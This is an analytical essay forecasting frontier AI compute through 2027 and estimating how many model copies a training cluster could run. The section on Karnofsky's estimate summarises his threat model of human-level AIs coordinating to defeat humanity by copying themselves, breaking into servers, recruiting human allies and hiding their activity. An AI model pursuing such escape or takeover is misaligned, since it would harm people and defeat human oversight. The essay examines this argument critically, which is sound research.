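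Anthropic's contracts suggest that 7 to 8 gigawatts is at least the right order of magnitude. Exame's *OpenAI diz a investidores que superou Anthropic em poder computacional* (2026) mentions deals with Broadcom and Alphabet for 3.5 gigawatts from early 2027. Amazon aims to add another gigawatt during 2026. With the 1.4 gigawatts Anthropic already had, the total is 5.9 gigawatts, not counting Colossus or other suppliers.

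The filing for Anthropic's share sale gives prices for its computing deals but not their capacity in gigawatts. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. The research firm SemiAnalysis assumes that renting a gigawatt costs around $12 billion a year, so $103 billion would rent between 8 and 9 gigawatts. Some of that capacity may arrive after 2027.

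OpenAI's own forecast is harder to check, partly because companies often announce capacity they have only contracted for. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI announced it had reached its 2029 target of 10 gigawatts in the US years early. OpenAI had contracted for 3 of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, so at least those 3 were very unlikely to be running yet.

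The largest new projects will also come online too late to count toward totals for the end of 2027. OpenAI plans about 8 gigawatts in Ohio in stages through 2032, and 3.2 gigawatts in Georgia between 2028 and 2032.

OpenAI may already be reconsidering the forecast. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed reviewing the 2027 figures after opponents of new data centres did well in November's elections, but had not decided anything. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the same week that the expansion would go ahead.

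SemiAnalysis makes a bolder forecast, projecting 10 gigawatts for SpaceX in 2027. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.5 gigawatts when complete, so most of the 10 gigawatts would have to be at other sites.

### How the AI 2027 forecast has done

A year before OpenAI's memo, Dean had reached a similar figure from the other direction, by starting with the factories. His compute supplement to AI 2027 breaks the growth of the world's AI chips into two parts. Each square millimetre of chip becomes 1.35 times as powerful a year, and manufacturers make 1.65 times as much chip area:

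1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

Dean rounded the growth of the total stock to 2.25 times a year. He didn't expect silicon wafer supply to be the limit before 2028, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines in 2023. The tighter constraints were fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. He assumed that capacity for both would double each year, but that more complicated chips would use up part of the gain.

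On these assumptions, the world's stock of AI compute grows from about 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share rises from 5–10% to 15–20%, which gives it 15 to 20 million H100e that draw around 10 gigawatts of power. Dean considered the forecast of total supply fairly well informed and independent of the scenario's story about AI progress. He was less sure which company would lead, and used OpenAI as an illustration.

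Epoch's estimates allow a score for 2025 and a provisional one for 2026:

| End of year | World stock, Dean | World stock, Epoch AI | Leading company, Dean | OpenAI, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million sold | 0.46 million | 0.39 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million running | about 1.6 million | 1.74 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 40 to 60 million sold (expected) | about 6 million | about 7 million (expected) |
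| 2027 | 100 million | no estimate | 15 to 20 million | no estimate |

Dean's figure of 18 million chips for 2025 was very accurate, falling between Epoch's figures for chips sold and chips running. He was a little lucky, because two errors cancelled out. Epoch estimates that there were fewer chips at the end of 2024 than he thought, but that the stock then tripled in a year instead of doubling as he expected.

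For 2026 both columns are forecasts. In May Epoch AI expected the world's stock to grow about as fast as in 2025, but said the rise in spending could bring growth closer to a doubling. Dean's 40 million is at the bottom of the resulting range for chips sold and in the middle of the range for chips running. His forecast for the leader also looks slightly low. So chip supply has kept up with AI 2027's forecasts, unlike the known training runs.

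To reach 100 million, the stock would have to grow 2.5-fold during 2027 if it starts the year at 40 million, or 1.7-fold if it starts at 60 million. The 2.5-fold growth would be faster than the rate Dean used for the whole period. Either increase would require further funding and electricity.

### A projection for OpenAI's fleet

OpenAI's forecast in gigawatts can be turned into H100e with one further assumption. Epoch AI takes 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 as an example of "low double-digit". Suppose also that the average chip in the fleet does 1.35 times as much computation per watt each year:

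12 GW ÷ 1.9 GW ≈ 6.3

1.35 × 1.35 ≈ 1.82

1.7 million H100e × 6.3 × 1.82 ≈ 19.5 million H100e

With Epoch's unrounded starting figure the answer is 20 million, the top of Dean's range for the leading company.

Dean also uses 1.35 for computation per unit of chip area, but he cites a slower trend of 1.26 times a year for computation per watt, which would lower the result to 17 million. OpenAI's fleet has improved faster than that, which supports using 1.35. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates by the power OpenAI has disclosed gives 0.52 million H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2023, 0.64 million a year later and 0.92 million at the end of 2025, an average gain of 1.33 times a year. However, OpenAI rounded its power figures, and the rounding error could be large for the 2023 figure of 0.2 gigawatts.

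To reach 19.5 million H100e, OpenAI's roughly 10 gigawatts of new capacity must also average about 1.8 million H100e per gigawatt. Nvidia's GB200 provides about 1.2 million per gigawatt, and Epoch's figures for Hyperion suggest about 2.3 million for sites that open around the start of 2028. OpenAI could therefore reach 19.5 million by adding GB200s in 2026 and their successors in 2027. If all the new capacity were GB200s, the total would be only about 14 million.

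Delays affect a fleet's computing capacity more than chip efficiency does. On the path to 12 gigawatts, capacity grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year, so a company six months behind schedule has a little over half the planned amount, or about 10.6 million H100e. Several of the largest sites of 2026 were two to five months late.

A count of known sites also gives a lower number. Epoch AI's June data includes dated plans for about 5.3 million H100e by 1 January 2028 at sites where OpenAI is listed as a user. That includes three sites OpenAI shares with Microsoft, and 2.0 million H100e in the United Arab Emirates, most of which would arrive on the last day. At the end of 2025, a similar count covered a little under 1 million of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e. If the count misses the same share in 2027, OpenAI's fleet will be between 9 and 10 million H100e.

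This estimate is probably too low, because Epoch adds a site only after construction has started, some of OpenAI's sites on the list have no dated capacity yet, and the company has signed large contracts with Amazon and others. Still, it suggests treating 19 to 20 million H100e as what OpenAI will have if its plan succeeds. A range of 10 to 20 million seems fair, and even the low end is almost six times what the company had at the end of 2025.

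OpenAI forecasts that Anthropic will have 7 to 8 gigawatts, which is 11 to 12 million H100e by the same method. Fleets of these sizes would be far larger than any one site. If Cedar Rapids opens on time with 3.5 million H100e, it will have less than a fifth of OpenAI's planned total capacity, so an estimate of copies based on the largest site will be at least five times lower than one based on OpenAI's planned fleet.

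## What could slow the build-out?

OpenAI's plan would multiply its H100e by about 11 in two years. That would require enough chips, electricity and permits for the sites, and funding. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been growing faster than the total supply of chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

### Chips

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that AI chip production grows only as fast as the slowest of its steps, which include making the processors, making the memory and packaging them together. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors. Ordinary memory would be too slow to keep them busy, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processors. Most HBM comes from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins the processors and memory on a shared base, and almost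 every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS.

In 2025, memory and packaging limited the production of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging that year, but only about 12% of the advanced wafers used to make processors. AI chip companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers for time on existing production lines, but they already used almost all the packaging capacity, so its supply could grow only as fast as TSMC added equipment. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.

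Dean's forecast for AI 2027 assumed about that rate. He also assumed that processor wafers wouldn't be a limit before 2028, which seems to have been wrong. By May 2026 the packaging shortage was easing, while wafers and memory had become the tightest constraints, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The 12% is an average over several generations of production line, but the newest AI chips all compete for one of them. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's latest TPU both need TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025.

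TSMC needs two to four years to build a plant. CNAS also notes that TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the success of ChatGPT. Memory makers had particular reason to be cautious, because earlier booms and busts had reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 to three.

Most of the new plants will open too late to add to the chips running in 2027. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of TSMC's October investor conference, reports that the second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027 and a new 3-nanometre plant in Tainan in the first half of 2028. Epoch estimates that a processor comes off the line about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and the chip then takes about three months to be up and running in a data centre. Processors made after mid-June 2027, including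 any from the second Arizona plant, therefore won't be running by the end of the year. TSMC's existing 2-nanometre plants are more likely to help in time, as the company expects their output to more than double in 2027.

The memory shortage looks likely to last even longer. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) reports that the company told investors its production is effectively sold out through 2029. SK hynix has an interest in predicting a shortage, but signed contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

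Production is still growing fast despite these shortages. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate it doubles every nine months, though growth was roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. Shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

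Growth of 2.5 times a year would be enough to reach Dean's world total of 100 million H100e. Manufacturers sold about 13 million in 2025, which brought the total to 20 million. At the same growth rate:

13 million × 2.5 ≈ 32.5 million sold in 2026

32.5 million × 2.5 ≈ 81 million sold in 2027

20 + 32.5 + 81 ≈ 134 million sold by the end of 2027

About 28 million of those chips would be sold in the last quarter, too late to be running, which leaves 106 million. If sales only doubled each year, about 80 million would be running. Chip supply is therefore the most important limit before the end of 2027, but the measured growth rate already includes the effect of that limit. Shortages make the forecasts for 2027 hard to exceed, but don't by themselves prevent them from being met.

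### Power and permission

According to CNAS, power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chips replaced it in 2026. The two limits interact because a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips. Microsoft named energy as its main concern in late 2025. A few months later, OpenAI executives said their main concern had shifted to chips.

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A big site not yet started will therefore add little before the end of 2027. Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than constructing the buildings if the region first needs new transmission lines and power plants. Some developers now build their own power plants alongside the data centre.

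OpenAI's lease in Ohio shows how slowly a signed contract can turn into computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to rent a campus in Pike County for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The site, a former uranium-enrichment plant, will have 4.25 gigawatts at first and could grow to 8, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US, backed by Nvidia*. Some reports give 10 gigawatts, probably because they count total power instead of only the power for IT equipment.

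OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts of its 8-gigawatt Ohio campus in 2028, supplied largely over the local utility's existing lines. The rest needs new power plants and transmission. The US Department of Energy lists 10 gigawatts of planned generation, at least 9.2 of it from natural gas, and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* notes that the later phases also depend on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Construction will continue through 2032.

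The largest lease OpenAI has announced adds nothing to its fleet in 2027. When the 800-megawatt first phase arrives, it would provide about 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. This estimate assumes the 2.3 million H100e per gigawatt that Epoch's figures imply for Meta's Hyperion site.

The terms with the local government weren't final three months after the announcement. In a term sheet dated 18 November, Pike County (2026) asked for public comments before signing an agreement with SB Energy. The company would pay $1.5 billion in place of property taxes if it builds all 17 planned buildings, and $120 million of that would be due even if none of them ever operates.

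In April, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had also decided against an expansion in Texas, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway.

More than 70% of Americans oppose the construction of data centres near their homes, according to a March 2026 Gallup poll cited by Gulf News. Support for a ban may be lower, since people often object to things near their homes that they accept elsewhere. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres in November and that the party won both houses of Congress.

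The new majorities take office in January 2027. Opponents can stop a project most easily before construction begins, so blocking projects would mainly reduce capacity from 2028 onwards. Power and permits are still a risk for 2027, mostly because they could delay sites already under construction. Fleets are growing so fast that even a delay of a few months would matter.

### Money

Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft, the five largest builders of data centres, had $230 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026. Understanding AI calculates that this was 118% more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, their capital expenditures equalled 2.3% of US GDP.

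Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle used to pay for the build-out from the cash their businesses generated. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the group's capital spending was growing about 70% a year and its operating cash flow only 23%, so spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter. On those trends, Alphabet, Google's parent company, would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Both reached it in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon and Oracle have also reached it, so only Microsoft's capital spending is still below its operating cash flow. A year ago, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after one quarter's capital spending, but in the latest quarter they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

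The companies are still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over several years. But they now depend on investors and lenders. AI companies including Google, Meta and Oracle have sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have always needed outside funding, and their suppliers increasingly help them get it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Investors lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the purpose, which buys the chips and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the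 unprotected debt pays 8.5%. Broadcom's backing explains only part of the difference, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

A similar arrangement, with Google as the guarantor, raised about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annual revenue when it announced this expansion, and much of the borrowing came before its revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI therefore thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

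Nvidia has made a still larger promise for the Ohio site, guaranteeing up to $105 billion of its value. If OpenAI left, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price and then try to sell the site, and Nvidia would cover any loss in value up to that limit, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing around $250 billion, but its shares fell 5% when the talks became public. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier helps to finance its own sales. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected that description, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease, as Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports. Nvidia may indeed never have to pay anything. The danger is that a fall in demand for AI would cut its sales at the same time as its guarantees came due.

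Investors became more nervous in the autumn. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter reports, with Alphabet losing 13% of its value. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its most recent funding round but raised $11 billion.

Revenue, however, has grown faster than spending. Industry-wide AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier, according to estimates that Understanding AI cites. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $81 billion between the start of the year and October, though growth slowed in the third quarter. The share of businesses paying for Anthropic's services has barely risen since July, according to data from the payments company Ramp, but existing customers are spending far more.

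In the third quarter, the five builders spent at an annual rate of $920 billion, or 2.7 times the industry's AI revenue, down from about five times a year earlier. But the dollar gap between spending and revenue has widened from about $340 billion to $575 billion, and investors have to fund it. The comparison is rough because some of the spending isn't for AI and other companies also build data centres, including SpaceX, which alone plans to spend $278 billion in 2027.

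Analysts expect spending by the largest builders to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then to stay roughly flat until 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, the growth in compute sold in 2027 would be:

(1.1 trillion ÷ 777 billion) × 1.35 ≈ 1.9

The same calculation for 2026 gives 2.5-fold growth, which matches Epoch's measurement. With 1.9-fold growth in 2027, about 95 million H100e would be running at the end of the year, not much below the 106 million calculated earlier. High memory prices could lower that figure, but the analysts may also be too cautious. Their forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

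A shortage of money is more likely to slow the build-out after 2027 than before, because lenders and builders have already committed funds to many of the sites due next year. A financial panic could still slow it in 2027, because investors release some of the money in stages. For example, the loans for Anthropic's TPUs are paid out in about 16 instalments as the chips arrive.

### Headroom

Even if funding and chip supply hold up, OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole only while other users still have chips for them to take over. Josh You calls this margin "headroom" in a May 2026 article for Epoch AI. The two companies together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

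In his illustration of a 20% share growing 33% faster than the total, the two companies quadruple their computing power every year while the world's only triples. After *t* years their share is:

20% × (4/3)^*t*

Their share of the world's AI chips would then be 36% after two years and 84% after five, and they would have every chip after about five and a half years. If the world total grows by a factor of only 2.6 a year, roughly what the projection from chip sales implies, their share would reach 47% after two years and 100% in less than four.

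The companies' actual targets leave more room. OpenAI's target of 19.5 million H100e, plus the 11 to 12 million that OpenAI's forecast implies for Anthropic, would total about 31 million, or 29% of a world total of 106 million. The two companies should therefore still have room to grow after the end of 2027. That room would run out sooner if Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI grew as fast. Together, the five developers started with about 38% of the world total, and at You's rates they would reach 100% in the spring of 2029.

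They would meet resistance well before that, because the other chips run recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and much else, and the companies using them have their own contracts and money. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, a rise that has been attributed mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Once the leading companies can't increase their share of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total stock. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world GDP. In You's view, this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

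Without such a boom, computing power would still grow, though more slowly, because new chips add to the old ones and keep getting better. If spending stays flat after 2027, as analysts expect, the total number of H100e ever sold would grow about 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029. By comparison, OpenAI's fleet has been growing about fourfold a year.

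## How does the compute that trains a model convert into copies of it?

A cluster can do as many operations per second after a training run as it did during the run. The number of copies it can run depends on how many operations per second each copy needs, which follows from the model's size.

For each token it reads or writes, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, hence the rule of 2 FLOP. Training adds a second pass, backwards through the model, to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* counts a token in training as three times as expensive as a token at inference. For a model with *N* active parameters that trains on *D* tokens:

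training compute *C* ≈ 6*ND*

running cost ≈ 2*N* per token

If the run lasts *T* seconds, the cluster does *C*/*T* useful operations per second. At the same utilization, it can afterwards process *C*/(2*NT*) tokens per second. Dividing by *s*, the number of tokens one copy writes per second, gives the number of copies:

copies = *C* ÷ (2*N* × *T* × *s*)

Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within the estimated range for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose it lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and produces a model with a trillion active parameters:

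10²⁷ ÷ (2 × 10¹² × 7.8 million) ≈ 64 million tokens per second

64 million ÷ 50 tokens per second ≈ 1.3 million copies

So a cluster that could do such a run in 2026 would already reach Amodei's order of magnitude on paper. It would need only about 160,000 H100e, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization.

In practice, running a model uses chips less efficiently than training it, mainly because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5% to 30% when it estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce with GPT-5. At 10% utilization, a quarter of the 40% in training, the number of copies falls to about 320,000. Epoch's range of 5% to 30% gives 160,000 to 960,000 copies.

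Even these numbers are ceilings, because they count only the tokens a copy writes. The model also has to process each new token of input, a stage that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* calls prefill, and this too takes about 2*N* operations per token. If a copy reads four new tokens for every one it writes, the cluster can run only a fifth as many copies at the same writing speed. The 2*N* rule also underestimates the compute needed for long texts, where the model does extra work to relate each token to the earlier ones. Companies can make up part of the loss by using less precise arithmetic. For GPT-5, Epoch assumed 4-bit numbers on chips that support them, such as the GB200.

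The formula becomes simpler if 6*ND* takes the place of *C*:

copies = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *s*)

The model's size cancels out of the calculation, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. In the example, the cluster processes 167 trillion tokens of training text in 90 days, so it can process three times as many in the next 90 days when running the model. The number of copies is large because models learn from far more text than any person does. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need almost a million years to read 167 trillion tokens.

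### How the number grows with training compute

Companies usually spend extra compute on both a larger model and more text. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. With *D* = 20*N*, training compute is 120*N*², so both *N* and *D* grow with its square root:

copies = √(30*C*) ÷ (*T* × *s*)

For runs of 90 days and copies that write 50 tokens per second, with utilization unchanged, this gives:

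| Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Training tokens | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.29 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 45,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 450,000 |
| 10²⁹ | 29 trillion | 580 trillion | 4.5 million |

A hundred times more training compute gives only ten times as many copies. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) similarly found that, in language models published since 2012, the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the compute for training, though individual models vary a lot.

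Longer runs make the growth slower still. A run four times as long on the same chips produces a model twice as large, and the chips can then run half as many copies. Since 2020, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4. If model size had followed the Chinchilla rule, the number of copies that a training cluster could run would have grown by:

√5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.6 times a year

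Companies don't have to follow that rule, and one that expects many users has good reason to train a smaller model on more text. The trillion-parameter model in the first example trains on 167 tokens per parameter instead of 20, so the cluster can run almost three times as many copies of it as the table gives for the same compute. If the model had 300 billion active parameters, the top of Epoch's range for GPT-5, the cluster could run 4.3 million copies.

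That smaller model would need 560 trillion training tokens, and there may not be enough good text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord puts the unused text on the indexed web at about 30 times what a GPT-4-level model trains on, but he considers good text the real shortage. A company can train on the same text several times, and the repeated tokens count towards *D*. If it enlarges the model instead, *D* stays the same. A cluster ten times larger that trains a model ten times larger on the same text, in the same time, can run exactly as many copies as before.

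The formula works for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, if *N* counts only the active parameters. A cluster has enough computing power to run ten times as many copies of a model with a tenth of the active parameters, although the inactive parameters still take up memory too.

Reinforcement learning changes the relationship between compute and training tokens. The model writes attempts, which takes 2*N* operations per token, and then learns from some of them, which takes another 6*N*. Each token it both writes and learns from therefore takes about 8*N*, and discarded attempts add to the total. The short formula with *D* no longer works, but the original formula does, because *C*/*T* is still the speed of the cluster. Reinforcement learning also lets a company use more compute without more human text or a larger model, but the company can run more copies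 afterwards only if it adds chips for this stage.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky reached a far larger number in 2022 with a simpler calculation. His blog post, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines that a company develops human-level AI in about 2036, meaning a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. He assumes that the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

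10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

With as much compute as it used for training, the company could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky compares this number with 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.

His result is an amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same cluster could run about 300 million copies at a time. If it took 90 days, the cluster could run 1.3 billion, but in another 90 days they would use as much compute as the training did.

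Karnofsky used the number to argue that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described systems so much cleverer than people that they could invent new weapons or manipulate anyone. Karnofsky argues that AIs with ordinary human abilities could also defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, because they could outnumber people and control more resources. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. He leaves why they would attack to later posts. He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by arguing that the AIs could recruit human allies, rent property through them and hide what they were doing.

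Karnofsky's argument about an AI takeover depends less on the number of copies than it first appears. In an appendix, he considers a world where people run very few human-level AIs, and thinks a single one could still break into servers, copy itself and earn money to expand. In the critique *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist finds his conclusion plausible but doesn't think it depends much on such large numbers of copies.

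Karnofsky took his framework from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Amodei was one of her two technical advisers, though Cotra says that the conclusions are her own. Her central estimate for the human brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes that an AI would be less efficient, and her central estimate for running one is 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the AI processes as much as a person does in a second.

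Karnofsky describes his 10¹⁴ as about a tenth of the report's central estimate, which is true of Cotra's estimate for the brain. Her estimate for the AI is 100 times his figure, and using it would reduce his result to about 3 million copies running for a year.

He also says that her central assumptions would have given him more copies, because they involve more training. Whether this is right depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much subjective time each useful piece of training data takes up. In her formula, training compute is the running cost multiplied by the horizon length and the number of such pieces:

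training compute = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)

A longer horizon raises the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it. Cotra thought horizons from one second to several years were plausible, so her median estimates of training compute range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. If each copy uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the lowest estimate would be enough to run only 30 million copies for a year, a tenth of Karnofsky's number. Anything above 10³² FLOP would be enough for more copies than he calculated.

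### How his inputs compare with current models

Karnofsky's running cost has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At 50 tokens per second, one copy needs:

50 × (1 to 6 × 10¹¹) = 0.5 to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second

If copies run at a quarter of training's utilization, each takes up four times as much capacity, or 2 × 10¹³ to 1.2 × 10¹⁴. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is near the top of that range and equals what the trillion-parameter model in the first example needs before adjusting for utilization. Cotra's 10¹⁶ is at least 300 times what a copy of GPT-5 needs before that adjustment. But GPT-5 couldn't do everything a remote worker can, and a model that could might well need more compute to run.

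Training runs are still far smaller than the one he imagined. Astra's estimated training compute is 500 to 1,250 times below 10³⁰ FLOP. The table shows how much of his result comes from each input:

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP/s per copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's inputs | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| His training run, Cotra's running cost | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million |
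| His training run, 20 tokens per parameter | 10³⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 million |
| The first example above | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around the end of 2030, well before Karnofsky's date of 2036. The company probably couldn't run several hundred million copies, because models would have grown by then. For a model that writes 50 tokens per second, Karnofsky's inputs imply a trillion active parameters and 167,000 trillion training tokens, a thousand times as many tokens as in the first example. Perhaps reinforcement learning could use that much compute. If the company followed the Chinchilla rule instead, the model would have about 90 trillion parameters, and the compute needed to run it would be close to Cotra's figure.

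The first human-level AI may also need much less than 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back from 2026 at Cotra's forecast. Her figures for spending and the price of compute were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, and they have improved about threefold a year. With the measured rates, an updated version of her model gives a median date of 2030, instead of the 2050s in her original forecast. Karnofsky notes that a later date would have increased his estimate of the number of copies. By the same reasoning, an earlier date reduces it, because the company would have a smaller cluster when the model was ready. Using his figure for the compute each copy needs, the compute from a 10²⁸ FLOP training run could run about 3 million copies for a year.

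### Trading training against inference

A company can also change how much compute a model needs for each task. Villalobos and Atkinson studied several ways of spending more on training to save on inference, or the reverse, without changing the quality of the results:

| Technique | Extra cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 times the training compute | 5 times less inference |
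| Pruning | 5 times the training compute | 10 times less inference |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 28 times the inference compute | 10 times less training |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1 million times the inference compute | 1,000 times less training |

Pruning means repeatedly deleting the least important parameters and retraining the rest. Its figures come from the largest of a set of image models. The wide range in the last row applies only where a computer can easily check answers, as in programming and formal mathematics. The first two techniques let a cluster run more copies. With repeated attempts, many copies may work on the same task, so the cluster completes fewer tasks.

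Reasoning at length has a similar effect. Ord cites Amodei's "millions" in the Forethought essay and points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A copy that thinks for longer is still one copy, but it finishes less work in a day. Ord also gives a rule of thumb, in which tenfold more inference per task is worth about as much as fivefold more pretraining. To match a tenfold increase in pretraining, a company would need:

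10^(1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 27 times as much inference per task

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the pretraining compute would need only about 3.2 times as much compute to run. The cheaper way to build a very capable system may therefore mean its developer can run far fewer tasks at first. Ord thinks the first human-level systems could cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they had large effects.

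The saving in training compute may not last, because a company can generate training data with the system that needs more compute to run, then use that data to train one that needs less. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A search through thousands of possible moves produced better choices than the model made without searching, and DeepMind then trained the model to match those choices without the search.

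How far companies trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, depends on how much they expect to use a model. In his Epoch AI analysis of how to divide compute, Ege Erdil argues that the two should get similar amounts. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, and that ten times more training would cut the compute needed for inference to a tenth. It can then use 10 units on each and get the same results with a total of 20 units instead of 101. Any further shift in either direction would raise the total.

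The trade need not be one for one. If multiplying training by 10^β divides inference by 10^α, a company that moves *t* steps in the other direction spends:

10^(−β*t*) × training + 10^(α*t*) × inference

At the cheapest split, a small step either way saves nothing. Setting the derivative to zero at *t* = 0 gives:

α × inference = β × training

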